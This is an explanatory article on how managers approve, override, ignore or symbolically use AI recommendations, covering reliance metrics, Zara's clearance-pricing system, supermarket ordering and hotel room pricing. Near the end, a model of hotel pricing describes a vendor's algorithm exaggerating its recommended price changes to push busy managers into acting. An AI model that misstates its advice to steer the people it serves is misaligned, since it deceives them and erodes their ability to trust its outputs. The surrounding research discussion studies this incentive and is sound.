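# How Managers Respond to AI Recommendations: Approval, Override and Symbolic Use

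## What an approver can do with a recommendation

Many organisations let software recommend decisions but require a person to make the final decision. For example, a pricing program proposes a markdown and a store manager confirms it, or a scoring tool ranks job applicants and a recruiter decides whom to invite. Software of this kind is an advisory system, and the approver is the person whose consent formally turns its recommendation into a decision. Researchers in management, psychology, economics and computer science study how approvers respond to advice because, good or bad, it affects an organisation only through that response.

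Managers don't have enough attention to examine every case or search every alternative, so organisations settle for options that are good enough. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, lists three ways AI eases this shortage: it sorts incoming cases, proposes options that would otherwise take much effort to find, and summarises long material. These gains make a system attractive even when its accuracy is imperfect. The paper also distinguishes predictions from recommendations. A manager who receives a demand forecast still has to work out what to do. A large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can propose an action and supply a rationale, so the manager need only consent.

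Organisations often have a person decide whether to follow a system's recommendation so that a human stays in control, according to Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Organisations also hope that the person and system together will do better than either alone, but many experiments have found that the pair does worse than the system by itself.

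Suppose a system recommends cutting the price of a coat from 60 to 45 euros. The store manager can follow the recommendation and approve 45. She can override it and enter 54. She can leave it unapplied, so the deadline passes and the coat stays at 60. She can rubber-stamp it by signing it unread along with two hundred others. Rubber-stamping means approving a recommendation without an examination that could have led to a different decision. She can display it, showing the system's chart to her regional director as proof of careful work while she sets prices by some other method. Or she can re-run the forecast with last week's sales added before she decides.

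Some of these responses leave identical records. If one manager studies the figure of 45 and agrees with it, and another just clicks through, the log shows that both followed the recommendation. If a coat is still priced at 60, a manager may have considered the recommendation and refused it, or nobody may have opened the message. A manager can display an analysis while responding in any of the other ways, and some people only pretend to use a system while they work as before (symbolic conformity). Adherence, the share of recommendations that approvers put into effect unchanged, is the easiest figure for organisations to compute, but it hides most of these differences.

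### Consulting a system and relying on it

A recommendation can influence only someone who looks at it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish between an organisation's choice to buy and deploy a tool, an individual's voluntary and consistent use of it, and reliance, which is the rate at which a person replaces an initial judgement with the tool's output. People can't rely on a tool they don't use. For example, a hospital may pay for a diagnostic model that a doctor never opens because no colleague has vouched for it.

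A manager's adherence rate depends on whether it includes decisions she made without opening the tool. Suppose she opens it for 200 of 1,000 decisions and accepts its advice in 190 of them. She makes the other 800 without opening it, and in half of those she happens to choose what the tool would have advised. Her adherence is 95% for the decisions where she opened the tool and 59% overall, but the tool had no influence on 400 of her 590 matching decisions.

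Yu and Talwalkar interviewed 16 people in American medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why they or their colleagues consult AI tools or avoid them. The interviewees gave reasons besides the accuracy of the advice. One, who worked in public health and welfare, said an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain than a colleague's, which can be put down to something like a lack of diligence. A lawyer complained that a defence attorney can cross-examine an expert witness but not a risk score. Only two of the 16 came from law, and five were primarily researchers, so the interviews are more useful for identifying possible motives than for estimating how common each one is.

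In their review of the experimental literature, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. Managers' survey responses that they trust the pricing tool are therefore weak evidence about what they do with its prices.

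### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance is accepting wrong recommendations that the approver could have caught. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring recommendations that are better than the approver's own choice. The distinction goes back to a 1997 article on how people use automation, in which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance "misuse" and neglect of a useful system "disuse". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, still uses "disuse" for failures that result from under-reliance.

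Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. An insurance clerk who pays an inflated claim because the system recommended payment commits an error of commission. If the clerk misses a fraudulent claim because the system did not flag it, that is an error of omission. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research prompted by automation in aircraft cockpits. Errors of omission are especially hard to find afterwards if the system only raises alerts, because without an alert the clerk had no recommendation to accept or reject.

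Algorithm aversion is the preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs better, often after seeing the algorithm err. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions, applies it to any case in which people make more use of human recommendations than of AI ones. Researchers have also observed the opposite pattern, "algorithm appreciation", in other contexts, so people probably do not have one fixed disposition towards machine advice.

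The two biases are possible causes of over-reliance and under-reliance, which describe only what happened. Raees and Papangelis connect over-reliance with complacency and a belief that the machine is superior, and under-reliance with people's confidence that they can manage without advice. But an approver with two hundred files to review in an hour may accept wrong recommendations because she has no time to check them, without holding any belief about the machine. To change her behaviour, an organisation would do better to look at her workload than at her attitudes.

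### Why adherence is not enough

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right. One approver accepts them all. A second overrides 100, chosen at random. A third also overrides 100 but chooses them well, so that 80 of the overridden recommendations are wrong and 20 are right.

| Approver | Overrides | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
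|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 90 | 90 | 820 |
| Overrides selectively | 100 | 20 | 20 | 960 |

When there are only two possible answers, overriding a recommendation corrects it if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. The second approver overrides a random hundred, of which about 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and so ends with about 900 − 90 + 10 = 820 right decisions. The third overrides 20 right recommendations and 80 wrong ones, and ends with 900 − 20 + 80 = 960. Both have an adherence of 90%, but the third makes about 140 more right decisions. The approver who never overrode anything ends with 900.

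Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if a system is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, the accuracy of the final decisions can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%. For example, a system might be right about eight of twelve loan applications, and the approver might follow it on eight. At best, these are the same eight, and the approver corrects all four errors. At worst, the approver follows all four wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, so only four of the twelve decisions are correct. If *a* is the system's accuracy and *r* is the rate of following it, accuracy on yes-or-no decisions can be as high as 1 − |*a* − *r*| and as low as |*a* + *r* − 1|. For a given system accuracy, the rate of following determines the accuracy of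 the final decisions only when the approver follows every recommendation or none.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, points out that no particular acceptance rate is right, so researchers define over-reliance and under-reliance by whether the advice was correct. Schöffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, likewise conclude that studies must keep reliance separate from the quality of decisions. Experimenters can easily tell whether advice was correct because they know the answers, but a firm usually sees the outcome only of the option it chose. Jakubik and colleagues describe this problem in lending, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Similarly, the store that kept its coat at 60 euros never finds out how many it would have sold at 45.

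Knowing the outcome of a decision does not show how the advice affected it. A manager who accepts a correct recommendation may have changed her mind because of it, or may have already held the same view. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) infers reliance only from cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. If the first answer was right and the advice wrong, keeping the answer counts as correct self-reliance and dropping it as over-reliance. If the first answer was wrong and the advice correct, switching counts as correct AI reliance and not switching as incorrect self-reliance. This analysis requires a record of the first answer, so it cannot be done with an approval log that holds only the recommendation and the final decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure, in which people typically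 answer, see the advice and answer again. A weakness of these experiments is that 20 of the 22 tested novices rather than people who make such decisions for a living.

Recommended prices and quantities need a finer measure than a count of acceptances. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, a measure that also works for numbers. It comes from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" makes a decision after an "advisor" makes a suggestion. The weight is how far the judge moved toward the advice, divided by the gap between the judge's initial choice and the advice. If the store manager meant to keep the coat at 60 euros, saw the recommendation of 45 and settled on 54, an adherence count would record only an override, but the weight of advice would be 0.4 because she moved 6 of the 15 euros.

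Guo and colleagues have a deeper objection to the usual definitions. An approver might get 700 of the 1,000 decisions right alone and 850 right with the system's help, accepting 80 of its 100 wrong recommendations and rejecting 70 of its 900 right ones. Over-reliance then causes more errors than under-reliance. But the approver would have got 900 right by accepting every recommendation, which suggests too little reliance. The usual definitions also treat every accepted error alike, whether the approver's own judgement was far more likely to be right than the system's or no better.

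Their alternative starts from the reliance level, the probability that the approver chooses the system's answer when it differs from the approver's own:

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ]

Here *a* is the final decision, *y*ᴬᴵ the system's recommendation and *y*ᴴ the person's own first answer. An approver over-relies if γ is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall from the rational decision-maker's result into reliance loss, which comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They express both as fractions of the largest gain that person and system together could have achieved over the better of the two alone.

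In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, suppose that each approver had privately reached the right answer in all 100 cases where the system was wrong, but had done worse than the system overall. The largest possible gain is 100 decisions, from 900 correct to 1,000. The approver who accepted everything lost the whole gain by overriding too little, which is a reliance loss of 1. The other two overrode the ideal number of times, so they have no reliance loss, but their discrimination losses are 1.8 for the random overrider and 0.4 for the selective one. A firm that told all three to override more or less often would address only the first approver's problem.

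### Analysis as a symbol

All of these measures assume that people want a recommendation in order to decide better. In *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, the organisation theorists Feldman and March (1981) questioned this assumption. They observed that organisations gather more information than they use and still ask for more. People collect facts to justify a decision after making it, and request new studies before looking at the ones they have. "They ask for reports and do not read them," Feldman and March write. This behaviour would be wasteful if information served only to improve decisions, and they set out to explain why it persists.

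Some information goes unused because people can absorb only so much, or because it has no bearing on the choice at hand. Incentives also play a part. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations*, a blog essay that goes through the argument, gives the example of IT departments that gather and distribute data for managers in finance or sales. The IT departments have reason to care about volume, while the managers have reason to care about relevance, so nobody has much reason to limit the amount. Organisations also collect a good deal of information for surveillance, such as sales against target or hours worked, and use it in decisions only when something looks wrong.

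Fear of blame also encourages managers to order more analysis. They know that many of their decisions will look mistaken in hindsight. A manager who failed to ask for a study that would have revealed the problem is open to criticism, while few people will criticise her for ordering one that turned out to be unnecessary. Because the organisation bears most of the cost, ordering an extra study can make sense for her even when it is wasteful for the firm. The same incentive is one reason to expect approvers to re-run a system that has already given an answer.

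Feldman and March add that departments with competing interests often select and distort facts to support the plan they favour, and their opponents reply with facts of their own. Everyone learns to discount what they receive, so the amount of information grows as its credibility falls. A manager who suspects that head office tuned a pricing model to clear its own warehouse has a reason to ignore the model's recommendation that has little to do with algorithm aversion.

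Their central reason is that modern organisations value rational choice, so a manager who is seen gathering facts and weighing alternatives appears to be deciding properly. Colleagues and superiors can seldom judge the quality of a decision directly, so they go by visible signs of care, such as the amount of analysis behind it. Information then reassures them that the decision is legitimate and the manager competent, whether or not it changed anything. Symbolic use means obtaining or showing an analysis for this purpose. Such analysis may also improve the decision, as when a manager shows the chart to her director and also follows it.

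The article makes an argument about a pattern in earlier studies of organisations but does not estimate how much unused information is symbolic. *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* offers one competing explanation. It uses a formal model of organisational learning to show that political conflict can produce similar behaviour, with organisations changing course after learning little and learning a great deal when no change will follow. Models of learning from experience that leave out this conflict cannot produce these patterns.

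Analysis may also have an effect that isn't visible in any single decision. Lindquist (1988), in *What do decision models tell us about information use?*, discusses Carol Weiss's work on how governments use social research. Weiss found that officials seldom applied a finding directly to a choice. They used research to orient themselves to problems, and its concepts gradually entered policy debates over years. Lindquist notes that this account concerns research, which he distinguishes from analysis, the quicker work of comparing options and suggesting one. An AI recommendation is closer to analysis. A manager who ignores one recommended price for one coat is unlikely to change her thinking, but after a year of ignoring such recommendations she might learn that she discounts too late.

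Overcoming Bias' *Seeking Firm Info Hypocrisy Examples*, a blog post on why managers show so little interest in some kinds of information, quotes the view that decision-makers lose status by running an experiment or a prediction market (a market in bets on future events), because doing so amounts to admitting doubt. The apparent conflict with Feldman and March comes from the kind of information involved. A manager can commission a thick report, praise it and put it away, but an experiment produces a result that others can hold against her. An AI recommendation can work either way. She can mention it in a meeting to show diligence, but if it is stored with her final decision and the outcome is added later, others can use the record to test her judgement.

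## Zara's country managers and the price recommendations they overrode

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, recorded both the clearance prices its software recommended and the prices its managers chose. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, used these records to study when and why managers overrode the software. The data cover 374,366 pricing decisions on women's clothing in seven clearance sales, from winter 2010 to winter 2013. In each country, the country manager was responsible for the prices, with support from a small pricing committee.

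### The old rule

Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. Managers divide each group of products, such as basic skirts, into categories by their in-season price and set one clearance price for each category. Caro and Gallien (2011), in *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, give the example of skirts that had sold at 19.99, 24.99, 29.99 and 35.99 euros. Zara might mark the cheapest skirts down to 9.99 and sell all the others at 19.99. The three more expensive kinds would then stay in a single category, because company rules did not allow merged categories to split again. Each merger left the manager with fewer prices to set in every remaining week.

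Before they had the software, managers relied on a weekly report of each category's stock, its recent sales, and how long the stock would last at that rate. They had no written rule, but they usually cut a price either because the stock would outlast the sale or because they wanted to merge two categories. For example, if 600 skirts were left in week 3 of a ten-week sale and 50 sold each week, the stock would last until week 15, so the manager would cut the price. Most managers aimed to sell at least 90% of the initial stock.

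This rule keeps leftovers down, but it can cost revenue. Imagine a store with 100 coats that can sell any leftovers to a wholesaler for 3 euros each. At 30 euros it would sell 70 coats and earn 2,190 euros, including 90 from selling the other 30 to the wholesaler. At 20 euros it would sell all 100 and earn 2,000. A manager who wants to clear the stock will choose 20 euros and earn 190 euros less.

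### The new system and its pilot

Caro and Gallien worked with Zara on a system that set prices to maximise revenue. Its first part forecasts the weekly demand for each article:

ln λ = β₀ + β₁ ln C + β₂A + β₃ ln λ₋₁ + β₄ ln min(1, I/f) + β₅ ln(p/p₀)

Here λ is demand this week and λ₋₁ is demand last week. C is the quantity Zara bought, A is the number of days since the article reached the shops, and I is the remaining stock. The threshold f is the stock that shops need for a proper display. When stock drops below f, demand falls because the items left are usually the less attractive ones. The last term compares the clearance price p with the regular price p₀. If β₅ were −2, for example, halving the price would quadruple demand. Zara almost never discounts during the season, so the system began each clearance sale with price effects estimated from earlier years and updated them as new sales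 data came in.

The second part, an optimiser, searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the remaining weeks. It followed the company's rules that prices could not rise and merged categories had to stay together. Zara used only the coming week's prices, and the system solved the problem again a week later with new sales figures. The forecast treated each article separately, so it ignored customers who switch from one skirt to another when the second becomes cheaper, an effect an experienced manager might have allowed for.

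Caro and Gallien tested the system in Belgium and Ireland from January to March 2009, during the clearance sale for the autumn-winter 2008 season. The 2023 paper instead places the pilot in the summer sale of 2008. In Belgium, the system recommended prices for 12 groups of more classic clothing, while managers used the old method to price eight groups of more fashionable clothing. Ireland did the reverse. Seven other western European countries used the old method for everything.

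The pilot's measure of success, Y, was clearance revenue, including what wholesalers paid for leftovers, divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. In Belgium, Y was 0.5 percentage points higher for the classic groups than for the fashionable ones. In the seven comparison countries it was 2.2 points lower for the classic groups, so the system appeared to have added 2.7 points. The same calculation gave a gain of 2.6 points in Ireland, or 3.1 without one product group for which the team had repeatedly rejected the recommendations. Caro and Gallien averaged Belgium's 2.7 and Ireland's 3.1 to get 2.9 points. Since Y was usually about 50%, this amounts to 5.8% more clearance revenue. Including the rejected group would lower the figure to about 5.3%.

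The Belgian result is the more convincing of the two. Caro and Gallien repeated the calculation for 2007, when there was no pilot, and found a difference of 2.3 points in Ireland in the same direction as the later gain. This difference was not statistically significant, but was almost as large as the 2.6 points they attributed to the system. In Belgium the 2007 difference was in the opposite direction, so an existing tendency is unlikely to explain the gain there.

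Managers followed the system's recommendations very closely during the pilot. When the system and the old method disagreed, the pricing committee and the country managers discussed the difference and usually chose the system's price. The exception was the Irish product group that Caro and Gallien later left out. After a forecast overestimated a week's sales in that group by 35%, the team stopped trusting the system and used the old method's prices wherever the two differed. At first, participants in the pricing meetings judged the whole system by its forecast errors, and the researchers had to work to turn the discussion to revenue. The forecasts missed weekly sales by about 24% on average, but the system's prices seem to have earned more than the old method's.

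### Adherence in winter 2010

Zara gradually introduced the system in other countries up to 2012. Managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the system but could override it. Elsewhere, a franchise company ran all the stores in a country and could set prices as it liked. Both kinds of manager departed from the recommendations during the 2010 winter sale.

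| Winter 2010 | Own-store countries | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 34 | 22 |
| Followed the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut a price that the system recommended keeping. The average markdown, measured against the previous week's price, was 14.2% in the recommendations and 17.7% in the managers' decisions. The medians were much further apart, at 0% and 19.9%, but they exaggerate the disagreement. At least half of the recommendations were to leave a price alone, so cutting a modest share of those prices was enough to move the median from zero to the size of a typical markdown.

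The old rule could explain some of the higher prices as well as the lower ones. It kept a price unchanged if the stock was expected to sell out in time, even if an early cut would have earned more. In the Belgian pilot, for instance, the system cut prices slightly more than the old method in the first couple of weeks.

### How stock and workload affected overrides

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used a two-step Heckman regression on the winter 2010 data to see whether managers were still following the old rule. The first step estimates what makes managers more likely to override the recommended price. The second estimates what widens the gap between the manager's price and the recommended one, correcting for the fact that overridden prices are not a random sample. The gap is a percentage of the recommended price, so if the system recommends 20 euros and the manager sets 15, the gap is 25%.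 Both steps adjust for country, product group and week, so a general dislike of software in one country cannot produce the results.

For each category they calculated the week in which stock would run out at the latest rate of sale:

run-out week = current week + stock ÷ last week's sales

In own-store countries, each additional week that stock would last raised the probability of an override by 0.91 percentage points, from an average of 39.0%. It also widened the price gap by 1.25 points, compared with an average of 11.6% across all decisions. The effects were similar in franchise countries, at 0.98 points for the probability of an override and 0.90 for the gap. At these rates, managers would be roughly nine or ten points more likely to override the recommendation for a category whose stock would last ten weeks longer than another's.

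Managers in own-store and franchise countries responded in opposite ways to having more prices to set. Each additional price category in a product group made an override 2.64 points more likely in own-store countries and widened the gap by 2.62 points. In franchise countries it made an override 1.5 points less likely, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker, and had no clear effect on the gap. Overloaded franchise managers may have accepted recommendations without checking them. Own-store managers seem to have saved effort by returning to a familiar rule, which also let them merge categories and so set fewer prices the following week.

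Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the working environment caused this difference. Managers of countries where Zara owned its stores all worked at its headquarters in Spain, where they could compare themselves with colleagues and may have felt they had to prove their skill. Franchise managers made their decisions at separate companies and perhaps found it easier to leave complicated cases to the system. The pricing records cannot be used to test this explanation because they do not show what managers thought of their colleagues.

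The prices that managers chose when they overrode the system also fit the old rule. Managers in both kinds of country, especially franchises, tended to cut prices more deeply than the system recommended, and at the median they kept one category fewer. The screen probably encouraged this, because its designers had copied the layout of the old reports, which kept stock and speed of sales prominent. Psychologists call the tendency to focus on the most noticeable information salience bias, and the preference for an established way of doing things status quo bias. Managers could see unsold coats on the screen and in the shops, but the revenue from a higher price was only a forecast.

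Other motives could produce the same pattern, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge. A local manager might learn something from slow sales that isn't reflected in the forecast, or he may want the shelf space for the new collection. Caro and Gallien observe that many retailers clear stock for that reason, and they limited the number of prices the optimiser could use so that it would free up space as the sale went on. A manager who thought this limit too loose would also have cut slow-selling items further, even if he understood revenue correctly.

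The regression also has a technical weakness, because both steps use the same explanatory variables. This makes it hard to separate what leads a manager to override from what determines the size of the gap. The estimated correlation between the unexplained parts of the two steps is at least 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, which suggests the separation is fragile. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the data vary enough for the method to work, and they ran other models as a check.

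Nobody recorded what managers would have charged without a recommendation, so the data cannot show how many of the accepted prices were due to the system. The data also do not show which overrides were mistakes. The evidence that Zara's recommendations were better comes from the average result of the pilot, so some of the overrides in 2010 could have been improvements.

### Two changes to the screen

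Zara responded by changing what managers saw and left the optimiser as it was. In summer 2011 it added Y, the revenue ratio from the pilot, to the screen. Y showed managers their revenue so far in each product group relative to the value of their initial stock. In summer 2012 Zara added a reference point, which was the manager's own Y for the same group in the same week of the previous year. A Y of 38 on a scale from 0 to 100 is hard to judge by itself, but a manager who sees that it was 41 a year ago knows she is behind last year.

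Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared how adherence changed in franchise countries and in own-store countries. Showing managers Y alone had no significant average effect, with estimates between one and two percentage points. Adherence in franchise countries had been 46.4% in winter 2010. After the previous year's figure was added, it rose by about 9.5 points relative to own-store countries. This brought franchises close to the own-store level, though average adherence remained below 70%.

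Showing managers Y may have had little effect at first because the information was not entirely new. Caro and Gallien report that Zara's managers had long tracked the average markdown, which equals 1 − Y, and compared it across countries. The second change added a personal comparison, which may have competed with the old rule's comparison between the run-out date and the end of the sale.

The averages hide large differences between franchise managers. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca divided managers into quarters by their adherence before each change and estimated the effect on each quarter, in percentage points:

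| Earlier adherence | After Y appeared | After last year's Y appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +5.3 (not significant) | +15.3 |
| Second quarter | −1.5 (not significant) | +5.5 |
| Third quarter | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Highest quarter | −16.1 | −4.7 |

The gain from the reference point came from managers who had overridden the system most. Those who had followed it most closely became less likely to follow it after both changes, and their 16-point fall after Y appeared is larger than any of the gains. Perhaps a revenue figure gave these managers a reason to question recommendations they had accepted, but the study has no evidence on their reasons.

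Part of the pattern is probably regression to the mean. A manager whose adherence is unusually low or high in one period will tend to be closer to average in the next, even if nothing has changed. Grouping managers by their earlier adherence therefore exaggerates the rise among those who started low and the fall among those who started high. Regression to the mean cannot account for the average gain of 9.5 points, because that estimate includes all the franchises.

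The estimate of the average gain also has weaknesses. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so no randomly chosen group kept the old one. Own-store managers served as the comparison group, but they saw the same new figures and had helped improve the screen through their feedback. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, they had begun to take Y into account before it appeared on the screen. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that if the new figures also raised these managers' adherence, the comparison understates the true effect.

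The study could also overstate the effect of the reference point, because the estimate would include any other change that raised franchises' adherence in 2012, such as more training or encouragement from Zara's representatives. Franchises also began with lower adherence and so had more room to improve as they grew used to the system. The regression adjusts for the number of sales in which a country had used the system, but assumes that experience has the same effect in both kinds of country. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca rule out the possibility that a new screen merely reminded franchises that the system existed, because adding Y in 2011 would also have reminded them and had no such effect. They describe the results on the two changes as preliminary and recommend controlled experiments.

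### Whether higher adherence raised revenue

The abstract of *Believing in Analytics* states that the two changes "helped increase adherence and overall revenue". IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* goes further and attributes lower revenue to frequent overrides. In *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, Özdemir and Tenhiälä also cite the Zara study as evidence that overrides reduce revenue.

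The evidence for these claims is two plots of each country's average adherence and its Y, one for winter 2010 and one for winter 2013. Both measures were higher overall in 2013. But the collections and the economy had changed along with the screen in those three years, and the plots do not adjust for those other changes.

The study's main finding, that managers follow the system more often when stock is selling quickly, could also explain a link between adherence and revenue within a single sale. A country with a popular collection would tend to have high adherence and a high Y even if the recommendations were worthless. The pilot is better evidence that the system's prices earned more, because it compared prices set with and without the system. Measuring what the overrides themselves cost requires a different comparison, as in the work on car parts.

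### More recent evidence from shops

The Zara data end in 2013, and the managers were learning a tool unlike any they had used before. Newer field studies in retail, which mostly concern stock orders, find some of the same behaviour but also sensible overrides.

For *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, Li, Wang and Xu (2025) worked with a chain that introduced order recommendations in some stores and left others unchanged. The system used only a basic moving average of past sales. Even so, service levels (how reliably the stores had goods in stock) rose by 2.9% without additional inventory, and managers spent 36.5% less time a day on ordering. Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the system recommended, explaining in interviews that they expected increases in demand that it had not yet detected. They tended to delay recommended orders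 for slow-selling items because they worried about excess stock. This worry resembles the concern about leftovers at Zara, but the store managers who could see demand rising before the system detected it had a good reason to override its recommendations.

Özdemir and Tenhiälä found a clearer case of people relying on the wrong figure. They studied orders for packaged meat and ready meals at an upmarket European supermarket chain, where one employee in each store approved the system's order proposals for each product group. In the data behind their main comparison, employees left about 79% of 11,343 proposals unchanged. They ordered less than the system proposed in 20.7% of cases where the product had recently sold out, compared with 14.6% where it had not, although one would expect a sell-out to make people order more.

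Özdemir and Tenhiälä attribute this to the difference between sales and demand. Suppose a store sells all 20 of its ready meals by noon and could have sold 30 by the evening. The system estimates the missed sales and proposes a larger order, but the employee sees sales of 20 and thinks the proposal is too high. When employees reduced an order after a recent sell-out, the product was more likely to sell out again. Their habit of comparing proposals with past orders predicted reductions even more strongly. Zara's managers similarly held on to an established way of setting prices.

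Performance targets can instead lead managers to order more. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle*, a trade-press article on a May 2026 report by the food-waste charity ReFED, describes grocery managers who often override AI recommendations and order too much, and whose stores' targets penalise empty shelves much more heavily than spoiled food. The article gives no count of overrides, and several of its figures come from a company that sells such a system. A grocery manager who over-orders may be responding sensibly to what her employer rewards, and a better screen would not change that incentive. Pay is a less likely explanation for the overrides at Zara, which already paid its managers according to revenue.

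Researchers are starting to ask how much freedom approvers should have. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) study this question in the restocking of smart vending machines. They argue that unlimited overrides let human bias and noise into the decisions, while banning them would waste knowledge that people have and the software lacks.

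A randomised trial now under way, registered as *Algorithms and the Reduction of Information Overload* (Opitz, 2026), comes closer to testing Zara's reference point. From May to October 2026, 235 district managers at a retail chain with about 2,100 stores each receive one of three weekly reports. One group gets the usual sales and inventory report. Another also sees a benchmark for each store, predicted by an algorithm from past data and other stores' results. The third gets the benchmarks and a list of the figures that deviate most from them. The main outcomes are revenue and inventory losses. These managers receive a target but, unlike Zara's, no recommended action, so the trial can show whether benchmarks improve results but not whether they make managers follow advice.

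## Hotel prices and car parts, and the cost of inaction and overrides

Zara's country managers set clearance prices every week. In many other businesses, the old price stays in force until somebody changes it, so a manager can respond to a recommendation by doing nothing. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the managers of nine hotels usually responded this way. Their study appeared in *Management Science* in January 2026.

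### How a recommended room price takes effect

The data come from a European company that sells pricing advice to independent hotels. Almost six million daily records, covering about 14 months, give the recommended and actual prices of a room for a particular arrival date. Eight of the hotels are in resorts and one is in a city. They are family businesses with about 50 rooms each, so managers spend only a small part of their week on pricing.

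The company's algorithm uses bookings, competitors' prices, weather, local events, public holidays and the hotel's reputation. Hotels pay a fixed fee, but the company advertises how much its clients' revenue has risen, so it has a strong interest in good prices.

A manager who logs in sees the current price next to the recommended one. She can accept a whole set of recommendations with one click. To set different prices, she has to open more screens and type each one in. If she does neither, guests continue to see the old price. The University of Salzburg's summary of the study, *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, attributes the managers' slowness to the volume of recommendations. A hotel with five room types that takes bookings a year ahead has 1,825 prices to keep up to date.

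On average, the recommendation for a room changed every seven days, while managers changed the price every 35 days, so at most about one recommended change in five took effect. Managers were more likely to act on large changes. The chance that a manager would change the price on a given day was below 1% if the recommendation had not moved since the last price change, and just over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. Managers therefore often took days to act on even large changes.

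When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. These rates leave out the prices managers didn't change, so they make managers look more compliant than they were overall. When managers set their own price instead, they moved it by an average of only 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. These figures come from the two million records in which the manager's previous price had matched the recommendation, so any later gap reflects the manager's response to new advice.

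The managers' weekly schedules suggest they were short of time. One made 47% of her price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays. Garcia and colleagues found that the recommendations at the two largest hotels did not follow the managers' weekly patterns.

### Why managers ignore small improvements

An example with invented numbers shows how inaction can be sensible for a manager and still cost the hotel money. Suppose a price *d* euros away from the best price loses the hotel 0.05 × *d*² euros, and changing the price takes effort that the manager values at 5 euros. She gains from acting only if 0.05 × *d*² is greater than 5, so *d* must exceed 10. If a room is priced at 100 euros and the best price is 108, the hotel loses 3.20 euros and she leaves the price alone. If the best price is 115, the hotel loses 11.25 euros and she acts. Her inaction range covers every best price from 90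 to 110 euros.

The company that supplies the recommendations makes none of this effort, so it would like her to correct the small errors too. Suppose the current price is 100 euros and the best price is 108, but the company's algorithm recommends 112. A manager who believes the recommendation thinks the hotel is losing 0.05 × 12² = 7.20 euros, so she accepts. The new price is 4 euros too high, which loses the hotel 0.80 euros, compared with 3.20 at the old price. The hotel gains 2.40 euros from a change that took the manager effort worth 5 euros to her.

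Exaggeration stops working once the manager expects it. If she knows that every recommended change is one and a half times too large, she reads 112 as 108 and does nothing. Her inaction range also grows, because copying an inflated recommendation leaves her with a new error and is worth the effort only when the best price is more than about 11.50 euros away from the current price. Both sides would be better off in this example if the company could commit to honest recommendations. But as soon as the manager trusted them, the company would again gain from exaggerating slightly.

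Garcia and colleagues build this conflict into a fuller model. They measure prices as percentage changes since the manager's last update, and write the best price as

*p*\* = *x* + *y* + *z*

Here *x* is what the algorithm knows. The manager knows *y* as soon as she thinks about a particular room (the hotel's chef is on leave, for instance), and can discover *z* only by thinking harder. The loss again grows with the square of the pricing error. The algorithm recommends *r* = *x*/λ, so a λ of 1 means honest advice and a λ below 1 means exaggeration. The manager then decides in steps:

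1. She sees the recommendation and knows how busy she is. She can keep the old price at no cost.
2. If she gives the room her attention, at a cost *c*₁, she learns *y*. She can now copy the recommendation.
3. If copying looks unwise, she can spend a further cost *c*₂ to learn *z* and set her own price, λ*r* + *y* + *z*. The first term is the recommendation with the exaggeration taken out.

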